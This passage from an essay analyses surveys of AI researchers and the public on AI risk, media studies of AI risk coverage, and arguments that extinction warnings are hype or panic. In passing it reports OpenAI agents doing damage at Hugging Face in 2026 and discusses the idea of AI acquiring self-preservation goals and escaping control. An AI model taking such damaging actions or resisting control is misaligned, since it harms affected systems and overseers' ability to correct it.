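A member of the team wrote up the result for a wider audience under the headline *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* (Karanam). The survey does not support that headline, because respondents could give only one main worry and may also have been concerned about existential risk. Karanam writes in the article that 3 percent were "most worried" about existential risk, and that a larger group mentioned the control or alignment of AI. The article kept the qualification "most", but the headline dropped it before any outside journalist had covered the story.

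The ranking also depends on how the team drew its categories. Existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment add up to at most 8.4 percent, about as much as misinformation. A consistent regrouping would also merge the four categories about bad or careless use, which total nearly 25 percent, so harmful use by people would stay well ahead.

O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to the focus on extinction, and they criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters. But the two surveys' findings are compatible, because a researcher could give catastrophe a 5 percent chance and still worry most about misinformation. In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and 86 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, the highest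 share for any scenario.

AI Impacts considers its method stronger than UCL's, partly because its response rate was 15 percent against UCL's 4 percent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 15 percent counts everyone who entered any answer, while the 4 percent counts only people included in the analysis. In the AI Impacts survey, 14 percent reached the end. At UCL, 7.6 percent started the survey, 5.3 percent finished it and 4.3 percent were included in the analysis. Measured the same way, the AI Impacts rate was still two to three times as high.

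### How much the numbers can bear

About 58 percent of the AI Impacts respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. At a 15 percent response rate, they make up roughly 9 percent of the people invited. Extending the result to the 85 percent who did not reply requires assuming that they resemble those who did.

Critics doubt that the survey's respondents were representative. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation to take part. In *Scientific American*'s "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", she speculated that the survey attracted junior people who get less email and those "keen to have their voices heard", and objected that the six venues included no conference on AI ethics.

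AI Impacts has a good reply to part of this objection. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent, so committed activists cannot account for the figure. The reply does not cover researchers who stay away because they think such surveys are a distraction. When Grace asked people why they had declined the 2024 survey, only twelve answered, and two of them gave reasons of this kind.

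A self-selected audience can give very different answers from researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that used nearly the same extinction question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, about ten times the researchers' median.

Wording can matter as much as sampling. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Since the answers differ by 69 years on nearly the same event, researchers may not have a settled view of the probability of extinction either.

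An experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues discuss, makes the problem look worse. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts answers that a person who means a tiny probability would type 0 or 1, not 5, and that researchers who have thought more about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. The first point is persuasive about what respondents meant, but it does not show that they can estimate the risk well. AI Impacts recommends treating the figures as rough guesses.

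One way to get more informative numbers is to put the conditions into the question. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

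| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A newspaper could take either 0.08 percent or 10 percent from this table, a 125-fold difference, by leaving out the condition and the date.

The institute itself misreported an earlier survey. It asked panellists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress, and reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because a forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 25 percent if they expected a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid". A critic pointed this out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025),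 and an update in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) says that the institute corrected its report.

### Experts and the public

In surveys that compare experts with the public, the experts expect more good from AI. In the UCL survey, 87 percent of researchers thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in a 2023 survey. Less than 1 percent of the researchers expected no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the public. Both groups nonetheless chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three harms. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation.

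Whether experts see less AI risk than the public depends on how a survey asks about risk. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts to rate short scenarios drawn from a list of 71. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely and less risky than the public did. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey instead asked for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by 2050. The experts' median was 62 percent and the public's was 35 percent. The popular contrast between a frightened public and calm experts fits the ratings much better than it fits the forecasts.

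Polls about extinction are harder to compare with the researchers' answers, because pollsters usually offer words instead of numbers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in which 53 percent called it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. On the verbal scale that Grace and colleagues used for some other questions, "unlikely" covered everything from 10 to 40 percent. A researcher who answers 15 percent would therefore count towards the alarming "at least 10 percent" headline while considering the outcome "unlikely" on that scale. Some pollsters instead ask whether a risk exists at all. The headline of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (September 2026) would also be true of AI researchers, since most of them give catastrophe a probability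 above zero.

Questions about pace give steadier results. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A poll from the month before, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

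AI researchers may also have become more supportive of slowing AI development. In 2023, about 35 percent said somewhat or much slower global progress would make them most optimistic, while 38 percent preferred faster progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys used different questions, so their figures do not measure a trend.

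Few surveys test why some people see more risk than others. Yao and Xi (2026), in *Where Risk Travels*, applied the social amplification framework to a survey of 811 users of generative AI in mainland China. Users who noticed more "hallucinations", false statements that an AI system presents as fact, were also more likely to think that the media hyped AI. Those who perceived more hype saw more risk and were more willing to share information about it, but not more willing to check it. This result fits poorly with the idea that people who notice hype become calmer. However, Yao and Xi measured users' impressions of the media, not the coverage itself, and the associations they found cannot show which came first.

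### Doomers and optimists

Most AI researchers are neither pure optimists nor "doomers", although public debate often divides experts into these two camps. "Doomer" is a usually dismissive label for people who warn that AI could cause catastrophe. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and sorted people by how they perceived risks and benefits, according to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues. The largest group of scientists, 40.9 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2 percent of the public.

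Experts differ mostly in their expectations about the technology. In the UCL survey, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across all kinds of tasks, was inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as a worry (5 percent against 1 percent) and much less likely to name hype (2 percent against 10 percent).

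Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will become capable and whether people could recover from its failures. Prominent podcast guests are not a representative sample of the field, but the finding matters for anyone who shortens a warning, because these experts disagree about the conditions and time frame.

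AI researchers as a group do not expect catastrophe. Their median estimate of its probability is 5 percent, and misuse heads their list of worries. Concern about catastrophe is also not limited to company insiders with something to sell. In the 2023 survey, academics and industry researchers alike gave a median of at least 5 percent, and in the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, might suggest that only insiders are concerned, but a list of signatures does not show how many colleagues declined to sign.

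## Studies of how the media report AI risk

Since the late 2010s, researchers have studied collections of news stories and social media posts about AI to see what reaches the public. Their usual method is *content analysis*, which means collecting texts, sorting them by fixed rules and counting the results. The collections range from 74 Swedish articles to well over a million posts on Twitter (now X), and software usually sorts the larger ones.

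### Warnings without a disaster

Neri and Cozman (2020) applied the social amplification framework to Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018 to find out when and why people began to associate AI with risk. Users mostly associated AI with existential risk, and the association became popular only after the last quarter of 2014. No AI disaster set off the change, which Neri and Cozman attribute to experts who took public positions. They conclude that these experts had so far influenced public perception of AI risk more than any real accident.

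At Three Mile Island, the stations passed on news of a reactor failure, but with AI the experts' statements were themselves the news. In December 2014, for instance, the BBC reported the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind. Neri and Cozman point out that ripple effects need not be harmful, and count new companies and institutes among the effects of the AI warnings. They did not trace how a warning travelled from account to account, leaving that to later work, so their causal argument seems to rest largely on timing.

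Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, compiled a chronology of warnings about AI that prominent scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs, including Stephen Hawking, gave between 2014 and 2018. Galanos calls them "expanding experts" because they have undeniable expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. Galanos traced their statements from the press into government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate.

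Neri and Cozman may therefore credit some people as experts whom Galanos would not. If a newspaper printed "experts warn" above Hawking's exact words, a comparison of the wording would find no distortion, even though the headline misled readers about who was speaking. But the absence of AI researchers does not show that they disagreed, since most of those Grace and colleagues later surveyed gave catastrophe at least some chance.

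*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news articles from before and after the chatbot's release in November 2022. The study used "frame" in the linguist's sense, meaning the type of situation a word calls to mind. Words such as "risk" and "harm" evoke frames of danger. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. The warning frame's share roughly tripled, while the share of the frame for already being in a bad situation fell by about two-fifths.

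Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that coverage became more focused on risk, more alarmist, or both. Their figures are better evidence of a greater focus on risk than of greater alarmism. In 2023 AI researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, and a newspaper that covered it accurately would have used the word "warning" more often.

### How much of the coverage concerns extinction

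The broadest figures come from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which gathered English-language articles that national news outlets in 27 countries published online between January 2022 and October 2024. Paywalls and dead links blocked most of the downloads, leaving 42,853 articles. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the articles that described some effect of AI and summarise each harmful effect, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

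Of the 16,312 articles, 50.6 percent reported a societal harm, such as lost jobs or election manipulation. Legal harms and violations of rights appeared in 32.9 percent, and "cognitive" harms, such as relying too much on AI, in 14.2 percent. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for abusive or dangerous content and 1.9 percent for environmental damage.

The existential category is wider than extinction, since it also includes both loss of control that leads to war and AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. The 7.2 percent is a share of only the articles that reported harm. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, less than 3 percent of the whole sample.

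GPT-4o made many mistakes in the sorting. In each category that Allaham and colleagues kept, it found at least 70 percent of the cases the human coders marked, but in some categories only about 65 percent of its labels were right. Missed cases lower a category's measured share and wrong labels raise it, so the errors partly cancel out. If both figures applied to existential risk, its true share would be about 6.7 percent (7.24 × 0.65 / 0.70) instead of the measured 7.24 percent.

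A much smaller study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), found a similar pattern in Sweden in the ChatGPT era. Human coders read 74 articles, of which only nine were mainly about risk, a category that included claims of a major existential threat. Another 16 were mainly about ethics and ten about regulation.

It is therefore hard to argue that talk of extinction crowded other harms out of the news between 2022 and 2024. Allaham and colleagues think the press prefers to cover harms that are already happening. Researchers seem to have similar priorities, since few of those O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed named existential risk as their main worry. But the articles studied predate the incidents of 2026 and the September headlines about an Anthropic researcher's 10 percent estimate, so extinction's share of coverage may be higher now.

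### Tone by country and political leaning

Allaham and colleagues classified news outlets using political-leaning ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Among articles that reported harms, existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of those from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-leaning ones. Outlets rated least biased reported fewer risks in nearly every category. The share for existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0 percent, and lowest in Africa.

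Some of the finer breakdowns are based on too few articles to use. In Oceania, 23.1 percent of right-leaning articles covered existential risk and 61.5 percent covered societal harm. Those percentages would match three and eight articles out of 13, and Allaham and colleagues say that right-leaning outlets made up very little of the region's sample.

The same team looked more closely at the United States in Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. The American sample has 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. The study uses the same dates and article database as the global one, so its results do not independently confirm the global results. This time the team used seven risk categories from a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and GPT-4o matched the human coders much better, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

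| Risk category | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% of articles; for example, AI that spreads extremist content or baseless claims of voter fraud | 43.1%; for example, a government that makes AI "woke", or chatbots that favour left-leaning news sources |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9%; for example, mortgage software that rejects applicants of colour | 36.1%; for example, Google's Gemini depicting America's founders as people of colour |
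| Misinformation | 21.6%; for example, false information that misleads voters | 20.8%; for example, AI-generated content that affects elections |

Right-leaning outlets had a higher percentage for discrimination than left-leaning ones, but the examples show that the two groups mean different things by it. For AI safety failures, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI that might annihilate humankind. People who read only left-leaning outlets may therefore learn that AI is unreliable, while people who read only right-leaning ones may learn that it is dangerously capable. Because the MIT scheme puts both kinds of story in one category, the category's total does not show how much coverage was about extinction.

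British findings are less clear. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Brennen, which found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins examined headlines about ChatGPT and AI a few years later and found no strong polarisation.

Differences in coverage between countries can also have little to do with AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) examined 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 others, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini state the moral of each story in a sentence, reduce it to keywords and rate the story's tone. North American AI stories tended to draw lessons about risk, greed and scepticism rather than progress and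 cooperation.

But North American news was also more negative than news elsewhere on other subjects. The estimated chance that an AI story would be negative was 33.1 percent in North America and 13 to 15 percent elsewhere. For stories on other subjects, it was 40.8 percent in North America and 15 to 25 percent elsewhere. The gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0 when Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone.

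Adjusting for tone may go too far. Stories often sound negative because they draw a cautionary lesson, so removing the effect of tone also removes some of the caution. The two models also agreed only weakly to moderately on which keywords mattered most. Still, the comparison with other news is a useful check, and the gloomy tone of American coverage probably isn't a sign of special alarm about AI.

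Chinese state-aligned media are at the other extreme. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an analysis by Van Noort in which these outlets stressed national pride and optimism and hardly mentioned risk. This is attenuation in the framework's terms, and a study that looked only for exaggeration would miss it.

### Whether hedges survive

These figures do not measure how faithfully journalists report what experts tell them. One story might state that AI will wipe out humanity, and another that researchers put the chance of catastrophe at about 5 percent and disagree widely, but each would count once under existential risk. The figures also do not measure false balance, where a story gives two sides equal weight although the evidence is unequal.

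Some methods remove hedges before the analysis begins. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people make sense of AI, using 371,312 newspaper articles, 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts and 57 interviews with AI professionals. One of the main debates they identified is whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. They analysed only the text within two sentences of a search term in each newspaper article, on average 84 of 789 words. This suited their purpose, since whole articles gave largely similar topics, but it would not suit a study of hedges, because a qualification three sentences after a warning would be left out.

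In a study of ChatGPT's effect on the news, Ryazanov and colleagues read articles themselves and found that unexplained references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" had become more frequent. These phrases do not name an outcome, so there is nothing for a probability or condition to apply to. They may also be passing remarks in stories about something else rather than reports of anyone's warning.

A proper test would pair each expert statement with the articles that quote it and check which of the warning's five parts each article kept. Nobody seems to have published such a study for AI risk by December 2026. The MIT repository allows only a rough comparison of priorities. Misinformation ranked last of the repository's seven categories in the research documents, but above privacy and over-reliance on AI in the news sample. Even so, 46 percent of the documents mentioned it, compared with about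 a fifth of American articles. The documents try to list every risk, which news stories have no reason to do.

There is better evidence on how the media report science in general. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a thesis, describes a comparison of 1.1 million pairs, each consisting of a finding in a research paper and a news version of it. One model rated how certain each version sounded, and another checked for exaggeration. Journalists tended to state findings from the papers' abstracts with less certainty than the scientists had. This pattern did not hold for findings from other sections, and those from the limitations sections were more likely to be exaggerated. Scientists may write differently in different sections, which could explain part of this difference.

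This contradicts the common belief that journalists always exaggerate what scientists tell them. If AI news follows the same pattern, journalists are more likely to keep a hedge attached to an expert's main finding than one in a list of caveats near the end. The pattern is only a tendency, though, and Xinhua did drop the UN panel's caveat.

News outlets and Twitter users also present research differently. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, checked which of 20.9 million scientific papers from 2012 to 2019 received public attention. News outlets covered 3.3 percent of them and Twitter users 27.5 percent. The news articles tended to present research cautiously, whereas the tweets mostly just drew attention to it in a neutral tone. Such tweets leave out the hedges without exaggerating. The caution in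 a news story may come from the reporter rather than the scientist, and counting cautious stories doesn't show which.

### What audiences write back

Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, used the amplification framework to compare the South Korean press with its readers. From Naver, the country's largest news portal, they collected 56,468 articles from January 2023 to June 2024 that mentioned generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), and 68,393 of the most-liked comments under those articles. They then used software to group the texts by topic. The biggest topics in the news were business uses, robots, computer chips and the stock market, while commenters wrote about short selling, smartphones, game regulation and cryptocurrency losses.

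To compare risks, Kim and Jung took a list of 22 from earlier research and measured how closely each one matched each topic. They turned the texts into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

A value of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The news matched cybersecurity most closely, at 0.576, followed by misuse at 0.558. The comments matched misuse most closely, at 0.507, followed by the disruption of industries at 0.506. Kim and Jung conclude that the press and the public stress different risks, and that media amplification had limited influence.

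The numbers support this only modestly. Kim and Jung treat a similarity of 0.5 or more as meaningful, and three of the comments' top five risks fall below that. The cosine also measures similarity in topic rather than in alarm, so "AI will destroy jobs" and "AI will not destroy jobs" would probably score much the same. Kim and Jung acknowledge that they have no fully objective measure of amplification. Extinction is not among the 22 risks, so the method could not have found it. One commenter compared ChatGPT to the film *Terminator* and predicted that machines would enslave people, but the software classified the comment under cryptocurrencies.

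Hara, Kim and colleagues, in *Exploring the dynamics of interaction about generative artificial intelligence*, collected 50,487 X posts by experts and 36,315 public replies from the seven months after ChatGPT's release. The experts wrote mostly about education (22.4 percent), uses of generative AI (18.4 percent) and coding (17.6 percent). Risk was not a leading topic on either side, although the period includes the open letter calling for a pause. But the researchers searched for product names such as ChatGPT and DALL-E, which would miss a post about AI and extinction that named no product. They also counted anyone whose profile contained "scientist", "researcher" or "professor" as an expert, and only 15 percent of these people were AI scientists.

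Hara and colleagues coded 1,000 of the posts and replies by hand for the role each writer played. Expert posts that corrected an error received an estimated one-fifth or less of the likes of similar posts that corrected nothing (the coefficient was −1.74 in a model of the logarithm of likes, and e^−1.74 ≈ 0.18). That would be discouraging for an expert trying to correct a distorted warning. However, the estimate comes from only 99 expert posts and does not account for how many followers each writer had.

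Neither study can show that coverage changed anyone's mind. People who comment on an article chose to open it, and they may already have held their opinion. Even if the Korean comments had matched the news exactly, journalists might have been responding to their readers' interests rather than shaping them. To test whether coverage changes opinions, researchers have to assign which version of a story each person reads.

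## Are AI warnings marketing or panic? The arguments on each side

A legislator can receive a warning with every hedge intact and still ignore it because they think the expert has something to sell (the hype reading) or is panicking (the panic reading). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that criticism of warnings about existential risk gets plenty of media coverage, but very few scholarly publications develop it rigorously. Anyone assessing this criticism has to work out its premises from opinion pieces.

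### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 blog post for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was complaining about critics, such as professors and journalists, who believe a company's claims about its product but call the result terrible instead of wonderful. He was still making this complaint in 2024. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he accused critical researchers of studying newly hyped technologies rather than those already causing harm.

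Other writers applied the idea of criti-hype to the AI industry and its warnings. A Vice podcast introduced Vinsel by saying that technology could ruin us all, or at least "that's what people tell you when they're selling something". *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* used the term for an open letter on the dangers of AI and for the newspapers that repeated its claims. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about human extinction, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the probability above 10 percent within a decade. Richard Seymour called these warnings criti-hype too in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).

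As an argument for dismissing such warnings, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A technology that could wipe out humanity must be extraordinarily powerful.
2. Investors and customers pay more for powerful technology.
3. When someone inside an AI company warns of extinction, the warning therefore makes the company more valuable.
4. Insiders give these warnings, or companies allow them, because of this effect.
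5. The warnings are therefore poor evidence of danger.

Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, argues for the first three premises in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares, and argues that a machine able to end civilisation can surely handle some work emails. But Serazio does not assert the fourth premise, saying instead that the warnings help the sale "intentional or not" and that the risks can also be real. Seymour does not doubt Coxon's and Hubinger's good faith either.

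Without the fourth premise, the conclusion does not follow. A warning that would profit the speaker whether or not it was true is weaker evidence than one from someone with nothing to gain, but it is not evidence that the danger is absent.

Seymour also has an argument that does not depend on the motives of the people giving the warnings. Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers talk as if it had goals because this helps them predict its behaviour, and then wrongly treat those goals as causes that could generate further goals, such as self-preservation. If Seymour is right, this weakens the usual account of how AI escapes control. But OpenAI's agents did damage at Hugging Face in 2026 whether or not they had goals in Seymour's sense.

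The best evidence of companies using fear to sell is a television commercial Anthropic ran in July 2026, during a World Cup quarter-final. According to *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026), the commercial opens with a burning house. A voice asks who will "hit the brakes if we need to", and the picture cuts to a cemetery. The slogan is "There's hope in hard questions". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, commented, "i thought this was satire".

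The commercial, however, uses fear to advertise Anthropic's conscience rather than the power of its product. In a 2024 essay quoted in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar reason for stressing risks, writing that companies that talk about AI's benefits can "come off like propagandists". Being frank about danger can therefore earn a company trust, which is a commercial motive, but not the one in the first premise. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. If warnings of extinction helped sell AI, companies would probably use them more often in their paid advertising.

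### The regulatory capture charge

*Regulatory capture* happens when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. In October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Officials have since used the charge in arguments over legislation.

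Frightened legislators could plausibly pass strict rules that large companies can afford to follow and small competitors cannot. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, list licences, computing thresholds and costly compliance procedures as measures that could favour established companies over smaller and open-source developers.

They add that this depends on how the measures are designed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which they also discuss, required reports only on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a threshold puts the burden on the biggest companies and exempts everyone else. A law that required a licence for every model would burden smaller companies too. A legislator can tell which kind of bill it is by reading it, without knowing why Anthropic supports it.

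Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker passed on a rumour that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world (Fortune, 2026). Amodei replied in a long post on X, denying that he was responsible for the public's sense of doom and rejecting as false the choice between concentrating AI in a few hands and distributing it widely (Fortune, 2026).

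### Who gets to define the danger

Critics also object that the warnings give AI developers authority. If AI is an unprecedented threat that only specialists understand, the specialists who build it become the natural people to consult. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that decisions about energy, infrastructure and working conditions then look like engineering problems rather than democratic choices.

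In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), Ball says the industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Ball was dismayed that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. Ball thinks the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" rather than the probabilities. This criticizes a frame in Entman's sense, and it could be fair even if every newspaper had quoted Hubinger perfectly.

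But Ball's own examples of earlier warners are the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. None of them spoke for an AI company. The industry more plausibly spread an existing story further and added to its authority than invented it.

### Warners without a company

The fullest reply to the marketing argument is blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a corporate plot would be "incredibly dumb".

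To support the claim about outsiders, Alexander cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. A year earlier, only one wording of the question had produced a majority at that level, so the 2024 majority on this risk may also depend on the wording.

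Academics are not entirely independent either. Thais (2024) reports in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that many leading academic researchers receive substantial money from technology companies. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Alexander counts among the unaffiliated, worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the dangers. But financial interest does not always lead to alarm. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth 3 billion dollars and is not worried. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he runs an AI company should discount LeCun's reassurance for the same reason.

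Early warnings about AI are strong evidence that these concerns are not a recent invention. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence at length with Yudkowsky. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in an interview that competition between developers could become an arms race in which safety suffered.

These dates also fit a subtler version of the argument that the warnings are hype. According to Seymour, fear of dangerous AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, because conscientious people thought they should build the technology before reckless ones did. On this account, the warnings are sincere and also help raise money.

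### The tech panic cycle

People who favour the panic reading usually accept that the people giving the warnings are sincere. Grady and Castro's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (May 2023) describes a four-stage "tech panic cycle". In "Trusting Beginnings", few people know about a new tool. In "Rising Panic", activists, threatened industries, politicians and journalists spread fear until it peaks. In "Deflating Fears", people use the tool and see that many of the fears will not come true. By "Moving On", the tool is ordinary and the alarmists have found a new target.

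Their examples are printed books, recorded sound and film. In the 19th century, newspapers blamed novels for suicides and murders. In 1927 a physician at the University of Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. British politicians feared that films caused juvenile crime, until the Home Secretary told Parliament in 1932 that cinema probably prevented more crime than it caused.

The argument from these cases has five steps:

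1. Books, records and films each set off fears that rose, peaked and faded.
2. Most of the feared harms never arrived.
3. Generative AI resembles these technologies, and public fear of it is rising in the same way.
4. This fear will therefore fade too, and most of the harms will not arrive.
5. Legislators should therefore hold off on laws aimed at generative AI until the last stage of the cycle.

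The weakest part of the argument is its choice of cases. All three are ways of making and distributing culture, so they are a reasonable guide to fears about AI-written novels but a poor one to fears about AI agents in an energy grid. Including cigarettes would have made the sample very different, because their danger was real and the public worried too little about it.

Some fears also faded because people acted on them. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from making records, then lifted the ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro concede that many past concerns were legitimate and that society and markets often adapted to reduce the risks. This weakens their advice to wait, since laws are one way societies adapt.

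The cycle is also hard to test. By their account, the panic over books was under way by 1817 and did not subside until about 1900. If a cycle can last eighty years, nothing that has happened since 2023 could refute it, and a legislator who waits for the final stage may wait decades. So far, though, people have not become calmer as they have become more familiar with AI, and most Americans still think it is developing too fast.

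How much should past false alarms count? The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its record. If it has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the estimated chance that it happens next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, three false alarms out of three give a 20 percent chance (1/5) that the next one is real. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council sets AI "doomers" beside a Wikipedia list of more than 200 failed predictions of the apocalypse. Two hundred false alarms give a chance of about 0.5 percent (1/202), which would still be an enormous risk if the outcome were extinction. The rule is far too crude to estimate the danger of AI because it treats every alarm as alike, but it does show that a long run of false alarms lowers the probability without bringing it to zero.

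Any list of past extinction predictions will contain only failed ones, however dangerous the world has been, because only survivors can compile the list.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismisses existential risk on logical grounds. Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his argument from a podcast interview. He holds that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation. He also sees a contradiction in the feared machine, which would be clever enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule derails it. His demand for tests is reasonable, but the charge of contradiction is less convincing, because a system can be very good at achieving its goal even if the goal is wrong.

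### Evidence that could separate the readings

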